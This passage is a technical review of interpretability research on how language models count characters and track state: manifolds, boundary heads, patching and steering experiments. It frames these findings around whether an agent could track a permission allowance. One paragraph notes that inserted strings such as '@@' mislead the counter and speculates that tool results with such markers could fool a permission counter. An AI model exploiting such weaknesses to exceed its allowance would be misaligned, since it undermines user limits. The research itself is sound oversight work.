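Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads use the token lengths again, along with the first layer's estimates. In a 2026 archival version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues add that attention affects the count four times as much as the MLPs do, which is why they left the MLPs out of their account.

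Haiku therefore mostly recounts the characters used so far. At each new token, the first-layer heads attend to the newline and the recent tokens. Because they count in parallel instead of adding to an earlier total, two layers are enough for a line of 150 characters. Haiku stores the limit instead of recounting it at each token. It measures the length of each finished line at the newline that ends it, using a similar method, and later tokens read the result from there.

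### A curve instead of a number line

A linear probe on the residual stream after the first two layers predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's representation of the count is more complicated than a position along a single direction, with larger counts further out.

Ten sparse features respond to the character count, each over its own range. One, for example, is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters, and another from roughly 45 to 65. At most counts two are active at once, and the ranges widen as the count grows. When the residual stream was averaged for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, which the researchers call a manifold. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these averages. Position along the curve gives the count, and the ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve.

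A curve is more useful to a transformer than a straight line for representing the character count. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would require either very long vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. Transformers also rescale their vectors between layers, which makes it hard to store a number as a vector's length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

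The estimate is somewhat imprecise after the first two layers, where a set of 150 classifiers, one for each count, had a root mean squared error of five characters. "Aluminum" exceeds the limit by only one character, so a decision based on this early estimate would often be wrong. The representation becomes more precise over the next layers.

### Sensing the distance left

To compute how much room is left on the line, Haiku has to compare the character count at the current token with the line width it stored at the last newline. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads make this comparison by rotating the curve that represents one quantity relative to the curve that represents the other.

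A simplified version with only two dimensions shows how this works. Put each count $c$ on a circle at the angle $\theta c$ and use that point as the query. Put each width $w$ on the same circle, turned back by a fixed offset $\epsilon$, and use that as the key:

$$q_c = (\cos \theta c,\ \sin \theta c), \qquad k_w = (\cos \theta(w - \epsilon),\ \sin \theta(w - \epsilon))$$

The match between them is then

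$$q_c \cdot k_w = \cos \theta(w - c - \epsilon)$$

The match depends only on the remaining allowance, $w - c$, where $w$ is the line limit and $c$ is the number of characters used so far. It is greatest when $w - c = \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8$, the head responds most strongly at 42 characters in a 50-character line and at 92 in a 100-character line. If the model stored both numbers along a single direction, the match would be a multiple of $c \times w$, which keeps rising as $c$ grows and has no peak near the limit.

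With only two dimensions, the match has a broad peak. If the circle covers 150 characters, a count ten characters from the best value still gives a match of $\cos 24^\circ = 0.91$. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, so nearby counts are easier to tell apart.

Measurements in Haiku are consistent with this. In the residual stream, the directions for character count and line width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key weights, the similarity peaks close to 1, at counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer produces almost no such pattern.

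One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output is nearly the same with 5 left as with 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset, and their combined output distinguishes distances that look similar in the output of any one head. Gurnee and colleagues examined remaining distances of less than 40 characters, so their account covers the approach to the limit better than the start of a long line.

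### Whether the next word fits

The boundary heads activate features that respond to how many characters are left on the line, regardless of the next word. Later in the network, other features combine this distance with the length of the next word. On the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature in the graph is active when the next word would overrun the line. It made a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely, and its two main inputs were a feature for the word "aluminum" and a boundary feature. Another family of features suppresses the newline when the next word only just fits.

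Near the end of the network, Haiku represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next token along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the token fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors occur because Haiku predicts a different next word from the one in the text.

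The mechanism compares the remaining character allowance with the length of the next word. It does not estimate how much text is still to come.

### Deleting and editing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the count by deleting from one early layer the subspace that contains the curve. For comparison, they also deleted a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the curve's subspace made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline, and changed them little elsewhere.

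They also edited the count directly. At the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt, in three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. They ran similar tests on the two dimensions that represent the distance left. Deleting these dimensions mainly harmed the prediction of newlines, and replacing the value for the true distance with another changed the probability of a break.

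This is strong evidence by the standards set out earlier. The researchers could read, edit and delete the character count, and each edit affected the behaviour that should depend on it. Absolute token position can't explain the results, because it keeps rising through the document while the count resets to zero at each newline. The prompts don't print the count either. The number of tokens since the newline is a weaker confound. The model does use it as a rough first estimate, but the heads then adjust for token length, which shows that they also measure characters.

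### Inputs that mislead the counter

If the heads count characters from a newline, other text that they treat as a starting point should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the heads also attend to the string @@, which marks off sections in listings of code changes. They inserted @@ into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then split their attention between the newline and @@, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break correctly.

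They then inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same place. The original probability of a newline was 0.79, and with most strings a newline was still the top prediction. A few strings disrupted the prediction badly, including `>>`, `}}` and `||`, and most of these also look like code or separators. The more a string drew attention away from the newline, the more it tended to change the prediction.

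Inserting @@ could also make Haiku choose wrongly when the prompt explicitly asked which of two pieces of text was shorter, unless the part after @@ was longer than the alternative. One would expect this if Haiku had started counting at @@. A permission counter that relied on a similar marker might be vulnerable to tool results containing that marker, though nobody has shown that such a counter exists.

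### Replications in open models

The weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku aren't public, so others have looked for the mechanism in open models. The broadest comparison is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which covers five model families. It uses 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and measures how often each model predicts a newline in the right place. It then uses linear probes to look for the character count in each layer.

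| Model | Correct newlines | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.363 |

The better models also had smooth, twisting curves, so the general finding extends beyond Anthropic's model. In Haiku the count is already very readable after two layers, while in the open models T-Tech found the best probe somewhere between layers 3 and 18. Three dimensions captured between 94% and 98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, whereas Haiku's curve needed six for 95%. The models may really differ in these ways, but the set-ups also differ, because Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths.

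Because the limit is fixed at 150, T-Tech's probes also can't distinguish characters used from characters left. A probe result may reveal little about behaviour. The count was slightly easier to read in the smaller of the two Pythia models, yet the larger one placed newlines correctly almost twice as often.

T-Tech's results are only correlations. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added causal tests on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Their best probe, at layer 5, had an $R^2$ of 0.86. When they deleted the curve's three main dimensions at that layer, the average error at a line width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting three random dimensions made no difference.

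However, the damage depended on which three dimensions the researchers deleted. It came from deleting the directions along which the average activations varied most. The researchers also trained probes to read the count as a point on an ideal helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. Deleting the directions these probes found did little harm at widths up to 150, and only mattered on longer lines. As in Jiang's experiments on bracket depth, a probe can read the quantity from a direction the model doesn't depend on.

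Todd and colleagues then trained a small add-on to the model's weights to bring its activations closer to the ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. For line widths up to 300, the average miss fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct breaks reduced it to 4.6. The helix result supports the idea that the count representation matters, although shaping a random three-dimensional subspace in the same way also reduced the miss, to 10.6.

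Copying only the improved helix into the original model barely helped, and the average miss was still 12.9. Copying the whole hidden state at that layer reproduced the full improvement, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix that the later layers use. The helix accounts for 69% of the variance within its subspace for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extends to 300.

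### Limits stated in the prompt

The model has to infer the line width, whereas an agent's allowance is usually stated in its instructions. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied a case closer to the agent's by asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word. The model almost always got the length right for sentences of up to ten words, and its errors grew as the sentences got longer.

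Three attention heads in layer 18 attend from the sentence being written to the token after the requested number, where the model has stored the target length. Each head responds most strongly at a different stage of the sentence, and their combined response peaks just before the end. When the researchers replaced the stored length with one from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, the model became much more likely to write the final word early.

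The same heads handle lengths that the prompt only implies. In one test, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters) and part of a third. The model stored the length of the first two strings at their closing marks, much as Haiku stores line width at newlines. When the researchers replaced the activations at those marks with ones from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

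In these heads, the keys for target length and the queries for current position lie on matching curves, as in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues also found examples where the heads appear to be active near the end of tweets, table cells and cryptographic codes of fixed length. They selected these examples by hand and did not test them with edits.

The patching experiments changed the limit but not the amount used. The evidence that the heads represent current position is how well the queries and keys match. A request for exactly ten words sets both a limit and a target, so the number of words still allowed equals the number still needed. For an agent, the remaining allowance and the remaining need can differ.

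### When the count becomes useful in training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text and tracked how its representation of character count developed. The model's predictions became accurate fairly abruptly, at the same time as the curve representing character count formed.

Deleting the count subspace early in training had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, the same deletion did more and more damage and made the model less likely to predict a line break. The subspace therefore gained its causal role as the curve formed. Starting from smaller initial weights delayed the transition.

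All the lines in this experiment had the same width, so the model could learn to break at one particular count without representing a variable limit or comparing the count with it. The result is about how a representation of the amount used develops, and it doesn't show whether the comparison with a limit develops at the same time.

### From lines of text to agents

The line counter works over short distances. At four characters per token, a line of 150 characters has fewer than 40 tokens, and the newline marks where the count starts. But an agent's emails may be thousands of tokens apart, with no marker where the allowance period begins. If the user allows three emails for a whole job, the count must not reset when the agent starts a new subtask.

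A permission counter also has to register only the events that count. In a line of text, every token adds its length, which is available from the token itself. But whether an email was sent depends on several tokens together, such as the tool's name, its arguments and a result that confirms success. First-layer heads work only from individual tokens and couldn't detect such an event, so the counting would have to happen later in the network.

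Training strongly rewards counting characters, because wrapped text has many line breaks per document and each one the model misplaces makes its predictions worse. T-Tech suggests that differences in training data, such as the amount of formatted text, explain why Pythia-410m does so much better than the largest GPT-2 model, which has several times as many parameters. Ordinary text contains few records of someone using up a permission and then having to ask. Training on agent tasks could reward counting how much of a permission has been used, but only if the tasks include such limits and penalise the agent for exceeding them.

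The comparison with a limit seems more likely than the count to carry over to an agent's allowance. Dunefsky and colleagues found one set of heads that works with both stated and inferred lengths, in words as well as characters. An agent might be able to use similar heads to compare its total use with its allowance, but it would first need that total, and models often fail at longer counts.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models sequences of identical items and asked how many items each contained. Models typically counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Among 77 models that could answer with or without written reasoning, turning reasoning on didn't change the median limit.

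Dai and Fan also examined the internal states of six open models. Beyond the limit, a probe on an early layer still gave higher readings for longer sequences, but at the last layer the readings fell as the true count rose. Editing the direction from which the count could be read didn't change the answer when done at the final token, but in three models it did when done across the item positions in the middle layers. When they replaced the internal states of the last few items with those from another sequence, the count from that sequence carried forward, as we would expect if the models kept a running total. The line counter instead returns repeatedly to the newline.

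Identical items are unusually hard to count because a model can't write a note halfway through and then find the item it belongs to. Emails have recipients and subjects, so an agent can list them in its reasoning and count the list. In the same study, three models that reasoned in writing could follow chains of references and running updates at loads up to several times their counting limits, because they could write down each intermediate value and find it again.

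## Reading and changing a tracked state: permutation and entity experiments

Other experiments test whether models update a state as they read, or rebuild it when asked about it. They use puzzles in which the true state, such as the order of shuffled objects or the contents of boxes, is easy to work out after every step. None of these puzzles involves a used allowance, but a transformer could track one in the same two ways.

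### Shuffled objects

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas trained models to follow three or five objects through a series of permutations, or rearrangements. If the objects start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The order of the swaps therefore matters, whereas the order of emails doesn't matter when an assistant counts them. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and trained the models to output the order of the objects after every step. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text.

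They considered four algorithms that a transformer might use. The sequential algorithm applies one more permutation in each layer, so 100 permutations would take 100 layers. The parallel algorithm combines all of them in a fixed number of layers, which is possible with three objects but probably not with five. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. If $a_t$ is the permutation at position $t$, the hidden state there after layer $\ell$ holds the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ permutations:

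$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_{t-1}\, a_t$$

Seven layers are then enough for 100 permutations, because $2^7 = 128$. The parity-associative algorithm first computes parity, which is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach the current order. That rules out half of the orders, and an associative procedure then finds the right one among the rest.

The algorithms make different predictions about what a probe can read at each layer.

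| Algorithm | Final orders that a probe can read at layer $\ell$ |
|---|---|
| Sequential | Those of sequences up to about $\ell$ steps long |
| Parallel | All of them, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Those of sequences up to about $2^\ell$ steps long |
| Parity-associative | The same, but with parity readable for every length from an early layer |

In every model, the probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected under both the associative and parity-associative algorithms. A probe could read parity from early layers in some models, but only from the last layer or not at all in others.

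For the patching test, Li, Guo and Andreas used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation. They ran the model on one sequence, replaced one layer's hidden states at the opening positions with those from the other sequence, and checked whether the final answer changed to match. At the bottom of the network, replacing the first position was enough. Higher up, later positions also carried the difference, and the number of positions that had to be replaced grew exponentially with depth. In models with an early parity signal, some replacements recovered part of the other sequence's answer but not its parity.

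Every model that showed one algorithm's probing pattern also showed that algorithm's patching pattern. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which algorithm a model learned. The researchers found no sign of the sequential or parallel algorithm, though they caution that a model can match an algorithm's patterns without using exactly that algorithm.

The associative algorithm lies between keeping a running total and recounting. Each position builds its own total from subtotals, rather than adding the latest event to the previous position's total. If a model counted emails this way, three layers would give the number among the last eight tool calls, and eight layers would cover more than two hundred calls. A 32-layer model therefore isn't limited to the thirty or so emails it could count by adding one per layer.

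Parity is even closer to an email count, since a model can compute it by counting the odd permutations (those that take an odd number of swaps) and checking whether the count is odd. Models that used parity had early attention heads that attended mainly to the odd permutations. In the three-object task, one such head favoured them at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the purely associative models did so at more than about 6% of lengths. Attention heads might pick out sent emails from a list of tool calls in the same way.

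These models were trained with feedback on the correct state after every step, which strongly favored computing the state at each one. An agent's training data, by contrast, rarely states how many emails the agent has sent so far. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same algorithms on situations described in ordinary language.

### Boxes that change their contents

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested models without training them on the task. A prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions to add, remove or move objects, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". The model has to complete the phrase with the objects now in that box. Most of the results are for CodeLlama-13B.

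The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on the model's activations at the last word of the prompt. The first set was trained to read which box each object was in, and the second to read whether each object was in the box the prompt asked about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy, against chance of about 12%, while the second reached nearly 90%, against chance of about 50%. So the model had worked out the contents of the box it was asked about, but not the contents of the others in any form a linear probe could read.

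Probes couldn't read a box's updated contents at the instruction that changed them either, which suggests that the model doesn't update each box at that point and fetch the result later. If the model replayed the changes one by one at the end of the prompt, the box's earlier contents would appear there in earlier layers, but they didn't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel once it knows which box it needs.

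Patching experiments in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) support the same conclusion. The prompts put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, swap the contents of R and S, and ask what is in one of the boxes. Patching the end of the swap sentence had only a limited effect on one box. If the model had updated the arrangement by then, the patch should have changed the answer for every box. Patching the last position before the answer had a stronger effect, and it worked for all the boxes.

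In Oh and Demberg's account, each box shares an internal label with its original object, and the swap doesn't change these labels. When asked about Box R, the model replaces R's label with S's and retrieves the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to give the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

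Both studies suggest that models recompute a state rather than store it. Dai and Fan's evidence for a running total came from identical items, which have no names. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects makes models less likely to update a state as they go. Sent emails are like the boxes in this respect, because each call names its tool and a recipient.

The box and mail tasks differ in when the question comes. A model reading about seven boxes sees the question only afterwards, so if it kept every box up to date, most of that work would go unused. The mail assistant reads its rule at the start, so it could count from the first email. Researchers could test whether this matters by placing the rule either before or after the same history and probing at the last tool call. Attention only reaches earlier tokens, so the rule can affect the model's activations there only if it comes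 first. If a probe could read the total only in that case, this would mean that the model keeps the total because of the rule.

### States inside latent reasoning

Some experimental models reason in vectors instead of written text, and feed these vectors back in as though they were tokens. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked for intermediate states in a small model of this kind, which had three layers and produced six vectors before answering. It had to apply

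$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}, \qquad s_1 = x_1$$

to a list of numbers. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the state goes from 3 to 13 to 16.

With two updates, as in this example, the intermediate state was readable at all six vectors. With three updates, both intermediate states were readable. With four or more updates, usually only the last one or two intermediate states were readable, even when the list required 31 updates. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply, and on long lists even the last intermediate state was no longer readable.

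Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the past each update erases. Multiplying by 25 modulo 50 leaves only two possible results, so the model can discard nearly everything that came before. Modulo a prime, multiplying by any nonzero number is reversible, so every earlier input still matters. They found the same pattern in an automaton task, where the model receives a starting state and a list of operations that each map every state to a next state. On long lists, a late state was readable if some operations merged states, but not if all of them were reversible.

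Adding one to an email count is also reversible, so the first email matters as much as the latest. But counting is easier than these tasks because the order of the emails doesn't matter, and a model can add them up in parallel without computing each intermediate total.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The theory of transformers defines this difference precisely. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems from easiest to hardest by the updates they allow, using program variables as examples. Mail allowances fit into the same classes.

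| Updates allowed | Example | Mail allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | `let x = 4` | A count that stops at "three or more" |
| Overwrite | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The same count, if the user can renew the allowance |
| Increment | `x = x + 5` | An exact running total |
| Swap | `x, y = y, x` | None |

A problem belongs to the easiest class if the system can never return to a state it has left. That is true of a count that goes from zero to "three or more" and can't fall. If the user can renew the allowance, the count can return to zero, but repeating any one update still stops having an effect eventually. With an exact total, every addition continues to matter. (The theory covers only finitely many states, so the total has to wrap around at some maximum.)

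The paper proves that an idealised transformer can solve any increment problem using a number of layers that doesn't depend on the input's length. This transformer's attention spreads evenly over the best-matching positions, and its numbers are precise enough to represent every position.

Transformers of this kind probably can't track swaps among five or more objects if the sequence can be arbitrarily long. The argument assumes that circuits of fixed depth can't compute everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can ($\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$), which nobody has proved. If the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, a transformer can track the swaps with the associative algorithm. These results also depend on how one models attention. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) recounts early results showing that a transformer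 whose heads each attend to a single position can't compute parity, while attention that averages over several positions is more powerful.

A model could therefore compute a simple spending total from the record in a few layers wherever it needs it, without carrying a running total forward. But the theory doesn't show that training will teach a model to do this. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, transformers trained on sequences of up to 256 updates did well on the set-once and overwrite problems at those lengths, but got worse on longer sequences. Recurrent models, which carry a state forward, solved these problems and the increment problems at up to 64,000 updates.

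The paper also tested four proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They did well on set-once and overwrite problems, but on increments and swaps they fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The increment task is harder than counting emails, since values wrap around and there are several variables to follow, but agents' histories often reach these lengths. A capped count doesn't need to be as accurate as an exact total, because an agent that has sent six emails and notices only four will still ask.

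### Why an edit may not last

Suppose researchers find a direction for "emails sent" and change the hidden state along it at one token in a middle layer. The change affects that token's higher layers and any later token that attends to it in those layers. Everything else stays the same, including the hidden states for the tool calls. If higher layers count the calls again, or read the total from another position, they will get the original number.

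In Liang and Pan's patching experiments, the effect of restoring a hidden state depended on its position. They ran their model with a wrong value for $x_2$ and restored the hidden state from a correct run at one position. This could restore all of the accuracy at the marker that opens the latent reasoning, about 80% at the first vector and about 70% at the second. At later vectors it restored none, although a probe could still read the intermediate state there. In another test, they let the answer position attend to only one of the latent positions, and each of the first four vectors could supply most of the accuracy alone. This suggests that restoring a late vector fails because it leaves several wrong copies in place, while an early repair can spread to the vectors after it.

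In other cases, later layers don't use the edited copy at all. *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models follow several characters, found that a character's tokens also hold information about the previous character. Patching this second copy didn't change the answers to questions that matched a name to a trait, whereas patching the copy in the character's own tokens did.

Tang and colleagues found something similar for removed objects. After an instruction to remove a jar from Box 2, probes could read the removal at "jar" and, more accurately, at "2". Erasing the signal at "2" did not make the model name the jar again, but erasing it at "jar" in an early layer did. The model seems to mark an object as removed regardless of which box it was in.

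### How often edits have worked

If models ignore the box when they remove an object, a model told to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3 should wrongly leave the hat out of Box 3. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations like this. When a model wrongly left out an object, they erased the removal signal at that object's token and checked whether the model then included the object.

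| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: dropped | Restored by edit | Llama-3.1-70B: dropped | Restored by edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Removing one of two identical objects in different boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Putting a removed object back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

These success rates are for the single best layer, so an edit at a layer chosen in advance might do worse. The 50% in the last row is based on only about three failures. Putting an object back is the situation most like renewing a used-up permission, because in both cases a later event has to override an earlier one. The edit helped CodeLlama least in this situation, probably because the model also had to get the order of the two instructions right.

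Oh and Demberg edited the labels that match a question to an object. In a group of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, they shifted the query at the last position from one label to another. The strongest attention moved to the intended box or object in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random direction of the same size. The same edit worked in 4% of cases in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 8% for a random direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the keys of the box tokens was most effective and moved attention in 40% of cases.

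Redirecting a model's attention doesn't necessarily change its answer. Editing only the box keys in Gemma-2-9B redirected attention in 42% of cases but hardly changed the relative scores of the two answers. Even the query edit shifted these relative scores by only 4.25 on average, while the unedited model scored the correct answer nearly 9 higher on average, so most answers probably stayed the same.

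### Turning two sent emails into three

Suppose the mail assistant has sent two emails and saved two drafts when the next request arrives. Researchers want to edit its activations so that it acts as if it had sent three emails.

If the assistant recounts the sent emails, researchers could make one of the drafts look like a sent email by changing the hidden states at the tool's name, its arguments and the confirmation. They would have to make these changes below the layers where the counting heads read those states. Alternatively, they could change the count at the request, after the heads have written it there. If they edit that position at too low a layer, the heads will add a count of two afterwards.

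If the assistant keeps a total, later layers might read it from more than one position since the second email, and the edit has to reach all of those positions. Changing only the latest copy could fail, as it did in Liang and Pan's model.

With either method, each new token the assistant generates can attend to the unedited calls, so the edit may have to continue throughout the answer. The assistant may also write the original count in its reasoning and read it back.

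Even if the assistant now asks for permission, the edit may just have made it more cautious. Researchers can check this by testing cases where one more email shouldn't affect whether it needs permission.

| Case | Unedited | Count raised by one | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sent, limit of three | Sends | Asks | Asks |
| One sent, limit of three | Sends | Sends | Asks more often |
| Two sent, limit of five | Sends | Sends | Asks more often |
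| Deleting a file, with no limit on deletions | Deletes | Deletes | Asks more often |

A strong edit for caution might make the assistant ask in all four cases, and a weak one might happen to affect only the first. To rule out caution as the explanation, researchers should vary both the number sent and the limit over a wider range. If the edit changes the count, raising it by one should make the assistant start asking exactly one email earlier at every limit. Lowering it by one should let the assistant send another email after it has sent three, but not after it has sent four.

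Oh and Demberg also found that shifting either the query or the keys in Gemma-2-9B redirected attention, but shifting both largely cancelled the effect because they matched again. A similar check would suit the mail assistant. Researchers could raise its internal count from two to three and its internal limit from three to four. One email would again be left, so the assistant should go back to sending without asking. If it still asks, the edit to the count has probably changed something besides the count.

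## Probes for how much output is still to come

Several research groups have trained probes to predict how much more a language model will write before it stops. The models had no limit to keep to, but the work still seems relevant to whether models represent how much of an allowance they have used. If activations contained both the total and the amount left, one might hope to find the amount used by subtracting what is left from the total.

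Agents can also state such forecasts in words, but these studies look for them in hidden states.

### Forecasting the length of an answer

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) tested whether a model's representation of the prompt encodes the length of the coming response. Merzouk and colleagues later ran a larger test with stricter baselines. They used two linear probes, each of which takes the hidden states of all layers at one token as input. The first predicts the answer's full length, $T$, from the last token of the prompt. The second predicts the remaining length, $r_t = T - t$, from each token of the answer.

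The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on seven datasets. In two of these, the model only has to count up to a given number or down from it, so the prompt fixes the length. The other five contain school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), problems with long reasoning (OpenThoughts-1k) and short factual questions (TriviaQA). Mistral wasn't tested on TriviaQA, which leaves 20 combinations of model and dataset.

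The simplest baseline always predicts the median length. At the end of the prompt, the probe's average error on the five natural-language datasets was 0.57 to 0.88 times this baseline's. For Llama on GSM8K, the average error was 42.3 tokens for the probe, 58.7 for the median, and 50.5 for a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary. The hidden state therefore contains more information about the answer's length than these surface features do.

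No predictor could reach zero error, because the models sample their words at random and the same prompt produces answers of different lengths. When Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers to each GSM8K question, the length of a typical answer differed by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine. Taking this as the lowest achievable error, the probe achieved about 69% of the possible improvement over always predicting the median length.

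### Does the forecast change along the way?

The second baseline, a countdown, is harder to beat. It takes the forecast made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for every token the model writes, so it needs only an initial estimate and the current position. If the probe applied during the answer predicts no better than the countdown, there is no evidence that the model updates its forecast.

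The probe's error was more than one token lower than the countdown's in 13 of the 20 combinations. The table gives both errors on the natural-language datasets as a share of the constant-median baseline's error, with the countdown first and the probe second.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.90 / 0.73 |
| MATH | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
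| MMLU-Pro | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 1.00 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.77 | not run |

On TriviaQA, the probe did better than the median for Llama, but the countdown did not, so the hidden states must have gained information about the answer's length during generation. On MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts-1k, the countdown did slightly better than the probe for both Llama and Olmo. This is a little surprising, since long reasoning should give a model many chances to revise its forecast.

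Much of the probe's success also comes from tracking position within the answer. As a control, Merzouk and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on labels shuffled within each answer. This control probe could learn how long an answer was on average, but not how the remainder shrank from token to token. Its error was 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real probe and 70.2 for always predicting the median.

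Still, the forecast of remaining length reflects more than position. In Qwen3-4B, single-layer probes had high errors in the early layers, improved through the middle third of the network and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues could read the length written so far much earlier, from layer 2.

### Probes that learn a shortcut

A probe might work on one dataset by relying on some peculiarity of it. Merzouk and colleagues therefore tested the probes on datasets they weren't trained on, and counted a transfer as successful if the probe's error was lower than that of always predicting the new dataset's median. Probes trained on natural language succeeded in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting never transferred to natural language. They succeeded in 2 of 28 cases, both times after training on counting up and testing on counting down.

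A likely reason is that in the counting tasks one number in the prompt determines the length. A probe can then succeed by using any direction that correlates with this number, even one unrelated to length in other tasks. With natural language, the direction has to predict length across many kinds of prompts. A probe for emails sent could easily have the same problem if researchers train it only on histories built from a template. It might learn some feature of the template that rises with each email, and then fail on real histories.

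### The jump at "Wait"

Models sometimes interrupt an answer to correct themselves, often with the word "Wait". If the hidden state contains a real forecast of how much output remains, the forecast should rise at these moments, because the model now has to redo some of its work. Merzouk and colleagues found 55 such moments in Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K. The predicted number of remaining tokens rose in 95% of cases, and the average change was an increase of 73. At comparable positions in other answers, it fell by 0.7.

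The probe may instead have simply learned to add about 70 tokens whenever it detects the word "Wait", because in the training data that word usually comes before a lot of further text. The comparison positions were matched on how far into the answer they were and how well the probe was doing, but not on the word itself. A better comparison would use "Wait" where the model isn't retracting anything, for example in a quoted line of dialogue.

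The probe's absolute forecasts were also poor in these 55 cases, 53 of which came from the quarter of answers on which its errors were largest. In the paper's example, the prediction rose from 71 to 277 tokens at "Wait", when 802 tokens remained.

### Steering the length of an answer

The average answer lengths of 155 to 283 tokens mentioned earlier came from steering Llama at layer 24. Merzouk and colleagues also steered it at layers 8 and 16, with less success. The table shows the average answer length in tokens at different steering strengths. No answer could exceed 1,024 tokens.

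| Layer | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 |
| 16 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

Steering at layer 24 changes answer length smoothly in the intended direction. The typical ratio of a steered answer's length to that of the unsteered answer to the same question rises from 0.65 at a strength of −8 to 1.21 at +8. At +12, however, 58% of answers reach the cutoff.

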